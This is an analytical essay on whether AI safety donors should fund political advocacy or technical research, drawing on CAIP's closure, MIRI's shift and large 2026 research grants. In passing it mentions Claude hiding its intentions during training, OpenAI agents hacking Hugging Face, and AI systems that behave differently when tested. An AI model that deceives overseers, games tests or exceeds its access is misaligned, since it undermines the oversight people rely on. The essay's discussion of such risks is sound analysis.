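Green-Lowe argues that AI safety should have more advocates than researchers because the activity closest to the goal should nearly always have the most people. He compares the field to a building crew. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters, but a crew of one carpenter and five surveyors will build very few houses.

That isn't a general rule, because the right ratio depends on how much support each central worker needs. An air force has far more ground staff than pilots because each aircraft needs a lot of maintenance for every hour it flies. Even if a field has too few people in one role, a donor still has to ask what the next person hired would add.

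Green-Lowe writes the value of AI governance work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If either is zero, the work achieves nothing. Because the two are multiplied, an extra dollar adds more value when spent on whichever one it would improve by the larger percentage.

He counted about 3.6 researchers for each advocate, so one more advocate increases the advocacy staff by 1.8%, while one more researcher increases the research staff by only 0.5%. If both cost the same to employ, the advocate is the better choice unless a 1% increase in research staff improves Q more than 3.6 times as much as a 1% increase in advocacy staff improves P.

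This calculation favours Green-Lowe, since it would be surprising if research had such an advantage on average, but averages can mislead here. Advocacy may achieve little until a coalition is large enough to pass a bill, so a few extra lobbyists might not increase P at all. The two-hundredth overview of AI risks doesn't help advocates, but a single researcher who works out how to verify a chip's location might help all of them. The formula also leaves out the benefit of research that companies and regulators use directly, without advocates.

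More funding doesn't always produce good advocates, either. Another commenter on the fourth post pointed out that people with a talent for AI research rarely have a talent for political persuasion, so donors can move money between the two fields more easily than they can move people. To recruit advocates, Green-Lowe suggests paying headhunters about 20% of a new employee's salary, training researchers who want to switch, and offering multi-year grants, since experienced lobbyists with mortgages won't join a group that has funding for only six months. He would start by doubling or tripling the budget of every existing advocacy group.

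That goes further than his evidence. He suggests that a good advocate might be worth ten times as much as a good researcher, but he doesn't measure this. A staff ratio also can't show that every existing group would use twice as much money well.

The CeSIA essay recommends one to three advocates for each researcher in US AI governance. Its author, who runs a group that does this kind of work, acknowledges his interest. To show how much political will could achieve, he cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and at 7% under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt later raised the 7% estimate to about 19%.

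Those figures show what total success might be worth, not what the next donation would achieve. If a $100 million advocacy campaign made such an agreement one percentage point more likely, it would reduce the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a percentage point, using the later figures (1% of the 26-point difference). That would be an enormous return. It would be much less impressive if the agreement became only a thousandth of a point more likely, and no one knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

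### Acting now or waiting

Some people accept the need for advocacy but want to postpone it, either to avoid provoking opponents or because a disaster might be more persuasive than lobbying. Green-Lowe thinks waiting won't avoid a fight, because companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears. He also thinks people learn advocacy mostly by doing it. A group that isn't ready to fight in Congress can practise in a state legislature or on a less controversial bill.

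One commenter replied that early advocacy had already done some damage. Safety groups took technical proposals to the Biden administration, whose support was enough to turn Republicans against ideas they had been fairly neutral about. Green-Lowe blamed the use of an executive order, which needs no support from the other party, and said advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. His Republican contacts in 2025 still seemed open to reducing catastrophic risks. The exchange makes a good case for bipartisan advocacy, but it also shows that succeeding with one government can make the next one harder to persuade.

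In discussing whether to wait for a disaster, Green-Lowe cites the spring of 2023, when warnings from prominent AI figures alarmed Congress but the field had no bill ready and no political network to support one. The CeSIA essay gives a more recent example from 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model made ministers' advisers more interested in cybersecurity. Their interest often went no further, and some asked whether the whole thing was hype. The essay concedes that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risks than all the campaign groups combined. If events matter that much, there is a good case for paying a small group to keep bills and contacts ready, but a weaker one for a large permanent increase in lobbying.

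### The case against donating to safety research

Some donors and campaigners extend Green-Lowe's criticism to technical research. Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning each year, argued in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) that research would quite probably fail to make superintelligent AI safe before it arrives. He was most optimistic about advocacy for government rules to pause or slow AI development. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he added that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research.

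A campaigner at PauseAI takes a stronger position in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a post about leaving effective altruism, the movement many of the field's donors come from. The campaigner predicts that meaningful technical safety work will begin only after an outside regulator has paused the development of more capable AI. A donor who believes this has little reason to fund safety research now. On this view, every dollar should go towards obtaining the pause, and research can resume when it would be useful.

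The case for moving money into advocacy depends on how much a donation would change the chances of research succeeding and of a pause happening. Pessimism about research isn't enough, since a donor might give research a 10% chance of succeeding in time and think a pause even less likely. Dickens's point about neglect is therefore the stronger part of the argument. If technical research already receives hundreds of millions of dollars a year and pause campaigns receive a few million, the first good projects in the smaller field may well be cheaper.

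The argument also treats research and advocacy as separate, although some research helps to persuade people. The head of CeSIA uses one experiment, on AI models that act against their operators, in all his presentations to policymakers. He used to think the field had enough such demonstrations, but changed his mind when he saw how well this one worked. He also wants studies of which arguments persuade officials, and research that could prove his own strategy wrong. If donors stopped funding safety research entirely, advocates would lose some of their best material.

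### Campaigns for a pause or a treaty

Green-Lowe thought an enforceable global pause would probably protect people better than audits, but he didn't ask Congress for one. When CAIP raised the idea, congressional staffers stared blankly and soon ended the meeting, but they invited the group back when it talked about compulsory audits.

Other campaigners have had more success with a blunt message. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, briefs legislators directly about the risk of extinction and asks them to sign a public statement. The CeSIA essay reports that its only staff member in Canada, Samuel Buteau, put together a cross-party group of members of parliament who signed, and that this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. An April 2025 post, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, describes an effort to get politicians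 to take extinction risks seriously that had a 33% success rate, even though the campaigner had no existing political network. ("LW" is LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's debate takes place.)

A politician risks much less by signing than by voting for a law that companies oppose, so these results don't show that a pause could pass. They do suggest that the reaction CAIP got in Washington isn't universal. Canadian legislators may also find it easier to support a halt because few of the leading AI companies are based in their country.

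The most prominent organisation to move from research to advocacy is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000 and spent most of its history on theoretical research. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritise policy and communications over research. It thought the field was extremely unlikely to learn how to control smarter-than-human AI in time. It also saw little chance that governments would agree to halt development, but the public reaction to ChatGPT had made it somewhat more hopeful that they might. Several of its theoretical researchers left that year.

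Green-Lowe wants to move money out of governance research because he thinks most of the necessary work is done, whereas MIRI moved away from technical research because it thought the work there was too far from done. A donor could accept either argument without the other, but only MIRI's is a reason to stop funding technical research.

Since then MIRI has addressed the public and governments. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Its technical governance team studies how countries could check that others are obeying a halt. Later that year the team published a draft international agreement, for which it had to decide how much computing power to allow and how inspectors would find hidden chips. Green-Lowe found these kinds of details missing from the orphaned policies.

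## The case for putting technical research first

People who put technical research first argue that legislators can make a company test its systems, publish the results or stop work, but can't require a method of making AI safe that nobody has invented. CAIP's model bill had this problem because it relied on auditors, who would have needed tests that could distinguish a safe system from one that only behaved well during the audit.

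Nobody has such tests for very capable systems. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), even the best models lack adequate safety guarantees and occasionally make mistakes on simple problems. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, argues in its *Safeguarded AI clarification questions* that ordinary testing won't be reliable enough to certify future AI, because the AI may exploit situations beyond human experience. British officials warned in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that without more progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend, powerful models could behave in ways that make governance harder.

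This argument is weaker when applied to advocacy for a pause. A government could ban the training of more capable models without knowing how to make them safe, and MIRI wants a halt because nobody knows how. But the government would eventually need technical research to judge when it could lift the ban.

### What supporters claim for research

Supporters think research results spread between countries more easily than laws do. A Chinese company and an American one could use the same method to monitor their models even if their governments never signed a treaty. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out a technical agenda drawn up with planners from universities and institutes in the United States, China, Singapore and Canada. It covers how to specify what a system should do, check that it does it, and monitor it in use.

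Technical research can also produce lasting results, such as proofs, whereas a president can revoke an executive order. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a new non-profit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, wants to find methods comparable to the basic building blocks of cryptography, and hopes they would still work on superintelligent systems. Experimental results are less durable, since findings about one model may not hold for its successor.

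Another argument is that the field has many people with research training and few with political experience. Geoffrey Irving, for example, did important early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main technique companies use to make models behave as people want, and he would probably achieve less as a lobbyist. But the field's mix of skills partly reflects what donors funded in the past, so it is a better guide to spending this year than to spending over a decade.

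Finally, supporters think failed research does little harm. Resolution, the non-profit Irving now leads, describes its work as a set of bets that could all fail but would be worthwhile if any succeeded. If ten independent projects each had a 5% chance of success, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would succeed. But the projects aren't fully independent, because they may all be too late if superintelligence arrives in two years.

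A failed project can also do harm beyond wasting money. Resolution acknowledges that the field is short of experienced researchers and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. Research that only appears to succeed could do more harm, because it might persuade a company to release a dangerous system.

### What the 2026 grants pay for

Three of Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants, to Resolution, Redwood Research and a new institute for mathematicians, total more than $240 million. That is roughly a quarter of what it expected to commit that year to technical safety, security and field-building.

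Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, which describes the grant as its largest for AI safety. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) puts that at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a non-profit. Irving was previously chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. His team combines researchers from that institute with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want good reasons to believe that it will behave as safely in the world as it does in tests. If they find only obstacles, they intend to publish those as evidence that alignment is hard.

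According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and how much computing the group needs. Some of the base is for grants to other researchers. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff two years after its launch, and had nearly 30 when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* advertised for a chief operating officer. If the full grant employed an average of 50 people for three years, it would come to just over $1 million per person per year.

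Computing is one reason for the high cost. Resolution will pay for heavy use of AI models that write code and attempt proofs, and for chips to run small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs. It also has to compete with AI companies for staff, so it pays much more than universities and non-profits usually do, though it can't match the shares that companies offer. Security adds to the cost, because companies may refuse to give outsiders their most capable models without it.

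The same $160 million would employ all 56 of the US advocates Green-Lowe counted for about seven years, if each cost $400,000 a year. A donor who prefers Resolution must think its research is unusually promising, or doubt that advocacy groups could use that much money well.

Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported $36 million, which may be about one year's share. Redwood specialises in AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were working against its developers. Redwood's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes experiments with Anthropic in which the Claude model sometimes hid its intentions during training. Redwood's results are mostly experimental, and it can apply them quickly. In August 2026, its chief scientist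 and two people from the evaluation group METR published an investigation into how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The smallest of the three grants is an initial $10 million for the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Coefficient approved it 12 days after first speaking to Jacob Tsimerman, who in July 2026 won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that Tsimerman had announced he would take a job at OpenAI but instead founded the institute with Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher. The institute's first research semester begins in January 2027.

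A new AI safety institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area to spend a semester with people who build advanced models, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The professors are supposed to develop reusable methods for measuring AI risks. Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, argues that mathematics is critical to understanding a technology's foundations precisely.

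Interested mathematicians may not be hard to find. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute based *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a six-week programme in late 2025, on the observation that many want to contribute. If five of the 30 professors stayed in the field, the initial grant would have cost $2 million for each, which looks cheap next to Resolution's budget.

Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* adds that the institute will publish without academic peer review to move faster. That makes sense if dangerous AI is a few years away. The risk is that people outside mathematics will trust a correct proof without noticing that its assumptions don't fit real AI systems.

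### Theoretical against experimental work

Supporters of theoretical research also object to funders' preferences. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by someone who kept a list of the field's funders for several years, criticises Open Philanthropy for favouring evaluations, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and academics whose methods couldn't work on superintelligence. The reviewer wanted Open Philanthropy to rely less on credentials and hire people who could judge conceptual research on its merits.

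The main argument for theory is that experiments on today's models may reveal little about much more capable ones. RESI considers testing crucial for finding failures but says testing can't show that important kinds of failure are absent. A system that could recognise tests might pass them all and then behave differently in use.

Resolution's plans for debate show how theory might help. In debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a judge decides between them, which could let people supervise systems that know more than they do. Resolution would like to prove an asymptotic guarantee, meaning that with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour would fall to a tolerably low level. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution hopes to prove one that holds under certain assumptions about training, rather than one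 for neural networks directly, and then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

A theorist could also find that debate won't work. Even if honest argument is the best strategy for both systems once they have settled into a stable pattern, ordinary training might never get them there. Timaeus's mathematics of how networks learn might show whether training can reach that pattern and when developers should step in during training.

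Funders had reasons to move towards experiments. Language models gave researchers something to test, and a grant-maker can often see within months whether an experiment has worked. Theorists had fewer results to show for their time. Resolution itself says that none of the existing non-profits working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their largest models.

A shortage of expert staff also affected which research was funded. Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, wrote that the technical team had only three people investigating grants. He had worked mostly on mathematical theory before he joined, and a colleague commented that without him the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and interpretability, because the colleague knew those subjects less well. After three calls with Coefficient,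 one critic concluded that it could fund conceptual work but that most of its grant-makers lacked the technical background. The critic also thought conceptual researchers were bad at describing the case for experiments fairly, which probably made them less persuasive.

Theory raises doubts about feasibility as well as speed. Proving that an AI system is safe requires a mathematical model of the world it acts in, and critics doubt anyone can make one accurate enough. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of this approach, replies that the model needn't be complete and that a monitor could switch to a trusted backup system if something unexpected happened. It also cites the approach's existing uses in aviation and railways. But a railway is far simpler than the world of an AI agent that deals with people and other software, so these examples are encouraging mainly for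 narrow uses of AI.

Theory is less neglected than it was. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, which retells a New York Times report, describes the Alignment Research Center, one of the best-known theory groups, as having only eight employees. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute together received $170 million, more than twice Redwood's grant, although much of Resolution's share will pay for experiments and computing. Governments are also funding theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* devotes one part of the programme to long-term mathematical foundations and another to applying existing tools to practical problems.

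The reviewer of funders would probably still object. Resolution lists some of the work the reviewer wanted, such as the mathematics of how agents with goals make decisions, but only as one of many interests. Funders have become more interested in theory that might soon improve neural networks, but there is less evidence that they want theory unconnected to present systems.

### Would AI companies pay for it anyway?

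AI companies already employ many safety researchers, so a donor might be paying for work that would happen anyway. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Google DeepMind teams for oversight, interpretability, automated alignment research and several other subjects. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertises more jobs on the company's AGI safety team. Some safety work also has paying customers. Apollo Research says many organisations now use Watcher, its product for catching AI agents that deceive people or exceed their instructions.

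Investors have far more money than donors. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that 29 new AI laboratories raised a combined $23 billion over two years. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8 billion and says a safe superintelligence is its only product. But it also plans to make AI more capable, and outsiders can't tell how much of the money will go to safety.

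Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They decided against it partly because they might need to warn people publicly that alignment was failing. They also think companies have concentrated on too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work at a company would have led the founders to focus on the same ones.

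OpenAI agrees with part of this. In February 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the company also wants research that would matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business among the other backers. But OpenAI's contribution was less than a twentieth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution, so companies' support is no reason for donors to leave the funding of outside research to them.

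The objection is therefore strongest for work that companies can sell or use immediately, such as monitoring software, and weak for theoretical work with no near-term product and for investigations of the companies themselves. Donors have good reason to pay for Redwood's work on the Hugging Face attack, since few people would trust OpenAI alone to investigate its own agents.

### Research that makes AI more capable

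Some safety research also helps companies build more powerful systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models easier to control and also made them much better products. The reviewer of funders suspects that parts of the Alignment Project's agenda amount to capabilities research. A similar dispute arose in the comments on the *AI for Math Fund*, which pays for AI tools for mathematicians. One commenter argued that the safety guarantees people hoped for would require more capable AI.

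Supporters can reply that another $160 million of ordinary research would hardly change the pace of development, since new laboratories have raised $23 billion, more than 140 times the Resolution grant. But a grant of this size could still matter, because a single good idea can spread through the whole industry. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly, after reviewing its results for possible harmful uses.

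Control research raises a less obvious version of the problem. If better monitoring makes a company confident enough to use a system it would otherwise have kept back, some of the safety gain is lost. A donor can reduce these risks by choosing projects carefully, but the risks still undermine the claim that failed research costs only money, and they mean successful research can also do harm.

### Getting companies and governments to use the results

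SaferAI's ratings suggest that companies often don't use good safety practices. Supporters of research answer that cheaper and more effective methods meet less resistance. Redwood says AI companies have built on its control research, and it advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic directly. But RESI, which exists to do theoretical work, says success will also require influencing policy, regulation and enforcement.

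Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will find a reliable safety method in time, and a 50% chance that every leading company would then use it. The chance of both is 10%. Research that raised the 20% to 30% would increase the combined chance to 15%, while advocacy that raised the 50% to 60% would increase it only to 12%. Advocacy would be the better use of money only if its ten-point increase cost less than two-fifths as much as research's.

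If a safety method were likely to be found but unlikely to be adopted, advocacy would have the advantage. The calculation also leaves out laws that could help without a new method, such as one requiring a pause. It still explains why people who are pessimistic about present safety methods but think a breakthrough is possible often want to fund research.

Technical work can also make advocacy and regulation easier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests what AI models can do and has built Inspect, a toolkit for running such tests. In May 2026 it agreed to share research findings and work on best practices with its Australian counterpart, and in June it began releasing more of the software behind its tests. Governments that use these tests can judge a model without relying entirely on the company that made it.

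Redwood worked with AISI on a sketch of how a developer could argue, step by step, that a model can't get around its safeguards. A regulator could eventually require such arguments. FAR.AI, a technical research group, planned a team to work with government institutes in Britain, the United States and the European Union on ways to check developers' safety claims. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists this team among the uses of the money FAR.AI raised in 2025, along with expanding its research staff from 15 to at least 30.

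In these cases, technical work gave officials better information and tools. An evaluation doesn't require a company to change anything, so its benefit depends on what officials can do with the result. Such research is most valuable where a government already has some power over AI companies or is likely to get it soon.

### What automated research changes

AI systems can now do part of the research. Resolution says coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, and leading models have made progress in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had made an important discovery in geometry. Tsimerman, who had tried to solve the problem himself, called the work impressive.

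Resolution argues that alignment research still needs people to decide what to study and to recognise mistakes. Choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and present models have much less of this judgement than the best human researchers. If people remain necessary, it would be a poor plan for a donor to save money now and buy computing later in the expectation that AI will do all alignment research cheaply within a few years.

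Resolution also argues that automation makes theory more valuable, because theory gives people another way to catch errors. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 research ideas, of which ten are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, leaving nine good ideas and 99 bad ones. If a theoretical check were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the experiment's, about eight good ideas and ten bad ones would pass both. Researchers could examine those 18 ideas far more thoroughly than 108. The advantage would shrink if both checks tended to make the same errors.

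This favours paying for a small number of experienced researchers and giving them a lot of computing power. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who need much mentoring, and it worries that this will reduce opportunities for people starting out. If other groups do the same, the field could run short of the experienced judgement that automation makes more valuable.

Automation may also fail. Resolution isn't confident it will work in time, even if the AI systems involved aren't deliberately deceiving anyone, because some mistakes in research are very hard to catch. Sampura Research, a non-profit founded by former Google researchers, may provide better evidence about where people are needed. It has raised $6.5 million to build a system that combines human and AI judgement and to compare it with AI-only systems and human reviewers, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning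 AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*.

Automating safety research could strengthen the case for funding either research or advocacy. If safety research becomes cheap and trustworthy, getting companies to use it will be the harder problem, and advocacy will be worth more. Delays would also become more valuable. If automated researchers could do a year's work in a month, a three-month delay before a dangerous training run could allow three years' worth of safety research. But companies would be using the same systems to build more capable AI, so a delay would help most if it restricted that work while letting safety research continue.

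## The case for funding advocacy selectively

Some grant-makers accept that advocacy can reduce the risks from AI but will fund only the few groups they consider very good at it. They worry more about paying for a campaign that makes later campaigns harder than about wasting money. A clumsy lobbyist can leave a senator's office hostile to the whole subject of AI safety, whereas few people notice a weak research paper.

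CAIP, the group Green-Lowe ran, is the best-documented test of this view. Donors funded it readily in 2024, but in 2025 eight funders and individual donors turned it down, and it closed.

### How a campaign can do harm

The most common fear is that AI safety will become the cause of one party. Most US bills need votes from both parties to get through the Senate, so an issue that only one party supports can stall for years. A group can make the issue partisan without meaning to, for example by hiring mostly from one side. The former CAIP employee who estimated advocacy's share of funding often wondered whether CAIP's own work was adding to polarization. CAIP tried to limit this risk by building relationships with both Republican and Democratic offices. There is little good evidence on how often campaigns backfire, so grant-makers rely mostly on judgement.

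A campaign can also get a bad law passed. Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year session on average, according to the former employee. Green-Lowe sees this durability as a reason to lobby Congress, but a flawed law would last just as long as a good one. Supporters of CAIP reply that a bill can include an expiry date or require Congress to renew it. That would help, although an expiry date also gives opponents a set time to end the law.

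Weak groups may also use up officials' attention. Staffers have very little time for AI safety, and a poor first meeting could take most of it. The former employee thinks groups on the same side mostly help each other, and points to Representative Bill Foster, who came to a CAIP event and later attended other events on AI safety. This is weak evidence, because Foster is only one congressman and, as a former physicist, may have been interested in the subject anyway.

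The Nucleic Acid Screening Act is a better example. It would have spent $5 million on developing customer checks for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA, to make it harder for a terrorist to order the ingredients of a bioweapon. Green-Lowe says CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, so there were no other groups to crowd out. Crowding out is more likely on prominent bills, where several groups want different changes.

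Skilled advocates are also scarce. Most in the field have at least ten years' experience, and there are few junior jobs. In September 2025 more than ten fellowships trained people for AI safety research, but none trained them to go directly into advocacy. CAIP had to teach its AI safety staff how to lobby and its lobbyists why AI might be dangerous. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee.

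If good advocates are this hard to find, doubling the funding could mostly pay for worse ones. But the shortage is also a reason to fund training, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider applications from anyone who wanted to start an organisation to train advocates.

### An expected-value example

Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of getting a good law passed, and the law is worth 100 units. The campaign also has a 5% chance of turning one party against AI regulation, which would block several later laws, a loss of 350 units. The expected gain is 20 units and the expected loss is 17.5, so the risk of a backlash cancels seven-eighths of the gain and leaves 2.5 units.

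A more careful team might reduce the risk of backfiring to 2%, which would lower the expected loss to 7 and raise the net value to 13. Increasing the chance of success from 20% to 25% instead would raise the net value only to 7.5. With these numbers, a donor should care more about a team's caution than about its persuasiveness.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will become partisan whatever the campaign does. The campaign can then cause that harm only in the other 40% of cases, so even the less careful team has an expected loss of 7 and a net value of 13. However, a good law is harder to pass in a divided Congress. If partisanship halves the chance of success, the expected gain falls from 20 to 14 and the net value falls from 13 to 7.

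| Assumptions | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk of making AI partisan | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| More careful team, 2% risk | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 5% risk, but AI has a 60% chance of becoming partisan anyway | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| The same, and partisanship halves the chance of success | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| The same, but the harm is a bad law rather than partisanship | 14 | 17.5 | −3.5 |

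The last row assumes that the 350 units of harm come from a bad law that Congress would not otherwise have passed. In that case the campaign does more harm than good, even though AI would have become partisan anyway.

The former employee argued that AI was entering politics with or without safety advocates, and the money since spent on the 2026 midterms supports that. But AI can be a political issue without being a partisan one, and groups that support candidates from both parties may help keep it from becoming partisan. The argument justifies a lower funding bar for advocates who work well with both parties, but it gives little reason to fund a group that might promote a badly designed bill.

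### What the Center for AI Policy did

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. It wanted Congress to pass laws that would make companies much less likely to develop or release extremely dangerous AI. It worried most about bioweapons, AI that rapidly improves itself, and people gradually losing power to AI systems.

Much of the volunteer team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe, hired as legislative director, ended up running the organisation while still writing its model bill. He also wrote all its funding applications until October 2024. CAIP reached its full size of ten people only in January 2025. By then it had three government relations staff, each with at least a decade of Capitol Hill experience, including a former legislative director for a Republican congressman and a former adviser to a Democratic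 congresswoman.

CAIP published its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, giving private auditors a larger role and reducing bureaucracy. The bill would have required audits and let the government act immediately against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could have sued for compensation. The nearest equivalent in Congress, which four senators introduced in December 2024, dealt only with the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

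CAIP's 406 meetings with congressional staff average about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. Green-Lowe says CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. That fits the total only if he meant a fairly small set of offices or CAIP's busiest months. CAIP also held eight briefings, which reached more than 150 staffers, and brought 14 university teams to the Capitol to demonstrate the risks of AI.

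CAIP's clearest results were edits to three draft bills. The changes included stronger powers for a safety office, financial independence for safety officials, and new powers for an agency that could use them well. The bills came from the offices of three fairly senior members of Congress, but CAIP wouldn't name them because doing so would have broken Washington's confidentiality norms. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

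CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security promises, in language similar to that of CAIP's candidate survey. Several offices had asked CAIP to submit proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and in May 2025 it was following up on fifteen.

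CAIP's budget of $1.6 million for ten people works out to $160,000 each. It had about six staff on average over nearly two years, so it may have spent about $1.8 million in total. That would be roughly $4,500 per meeting, or $600,000 for each of its three accepted edits. The true figures are probably lower because the first team worked for free, but three improvements to bills that died still look expensive.

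Green-Lowe would object to this way of judging CAIP. He wanted Congress to have a well-understood bill and advisers it trusted when a disaster or public pressure made it act, so most of the benefit would have come later, if at all. After two years, a group that is preparing well for such a moment can look to a funder much like one that is achieving nothing. The former employee said that nobody really knows whether CAIP had an impact.

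### How the money ran out

CAIP raised money easily in 2024. Several donors gave it six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe needed only about an hour of fundraising to cover a new employee's pay for a year. CAIP's most important known institutional supporter was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which backed it more than once.

In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. By May CAIP was spending $133,000 a month and had about $150,000 left. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI, the funding platform Manifund and two individual donors had declined to help. Green-Lowe still had five possible sources, but money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund would not have arrived before September. A private donor had pledged money to a planned sister charity, which was still waiting for IRS approval. Even if all five had given generously,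 CAIP would barely have covered its costs for the year.

He considered cutting staff but decided that CAIP couldn't do its work with fewer people. Two lobbyists were already covering the whole of Congress, and they needed policy experts and organisers to answer staffers' questions about whom CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its bill. He appealed to the public for donations, didn't raise enough, and closed the organisation.

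### Why funders turned CAIP down

People familiar with the field's funding told the former employee that CAIP's own failings were the main cause. The group had hired too quickly, which put people in jobs that didn't suit them and left it short of technical expertise. A reorganisation only partly fixed this. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the group's aims, and two members of the founding team left early.

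One founder, Thomas Larsen, left in spring 2024. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and writing. One commenter on CAIP's appeal suspected that his departure had damaged its standing with donors who trusted him. Green-Lowe came to agree, and thought funders had given the departure far too much weight.

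The former employee gave more weight to CAIP's mistakes after these conversations, which is persuasive from someone who wanted to defend the group. But funders had some responsibility for the fast hiring. When donors give six-figure sums after half an hour, a young organisation will probably grow faster than it should. Green-Lowe denies that he budgeted badly. He says a team of ten seemed modest given the money on offer in 2024. But he had no guaranteed income to pay the team, and by May 2025 CAIP's reserves would last about five weeks. With six months' reserves, CAIP could have waited for the autumn grants.

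The former employee also thinks funders set the bar for advocacy too high. One major donor told Green-Lowe that it estimated how much good a group's laws would do if they passed, and how close they had come to passing. Suppose a modest bill would do 1 unit of good and has a 20% chance of passing, for an expected value of 0.2. An ambitious bill that would do 50 units of good would be better if its chance were 1% (0.5) but worse if its chance were 0.1% (0.05). CAIP's bill would look nowhere near passing in either case, so the donor can't use this test to distinguish a long shot worth funding from a hopeless one.

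Another possible explanation is bias towards research. By the former employee's count, major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts, and they favour organisations with quick, concrete results. This may be why CAIP had so few other funders to turn to. It doesn't explain why donors were enthusiastic in 2024 and reluctant in 2025, since their backgrounds presumably hadn't changed. Money wasn't generally scarce either. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its main 2024 round was worth $19.86 million, and the following year's round was about three-quarters larger.

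Commenters on CAIP's appeal suggested other causes. One who works in government relations thought hostile press coverage of AI safety groups' wealthy backers might have scared donors away from federal policy. But Green-Lowe thought coverage had improved by 2025, so this explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Others suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoid groups that might slow those companies down. That can't be the whole explanation, because Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, paid for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's support of CAIP.

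Eight refusals are also weaker evidence than they seem. Some of the funders told Green-Lowe that they had heard from others that CAIP wasn't a good use of money. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good group. The chance that all eight will reject it is less than one in 10,000 if they decide independently, but 30% if the other seven follow the first.

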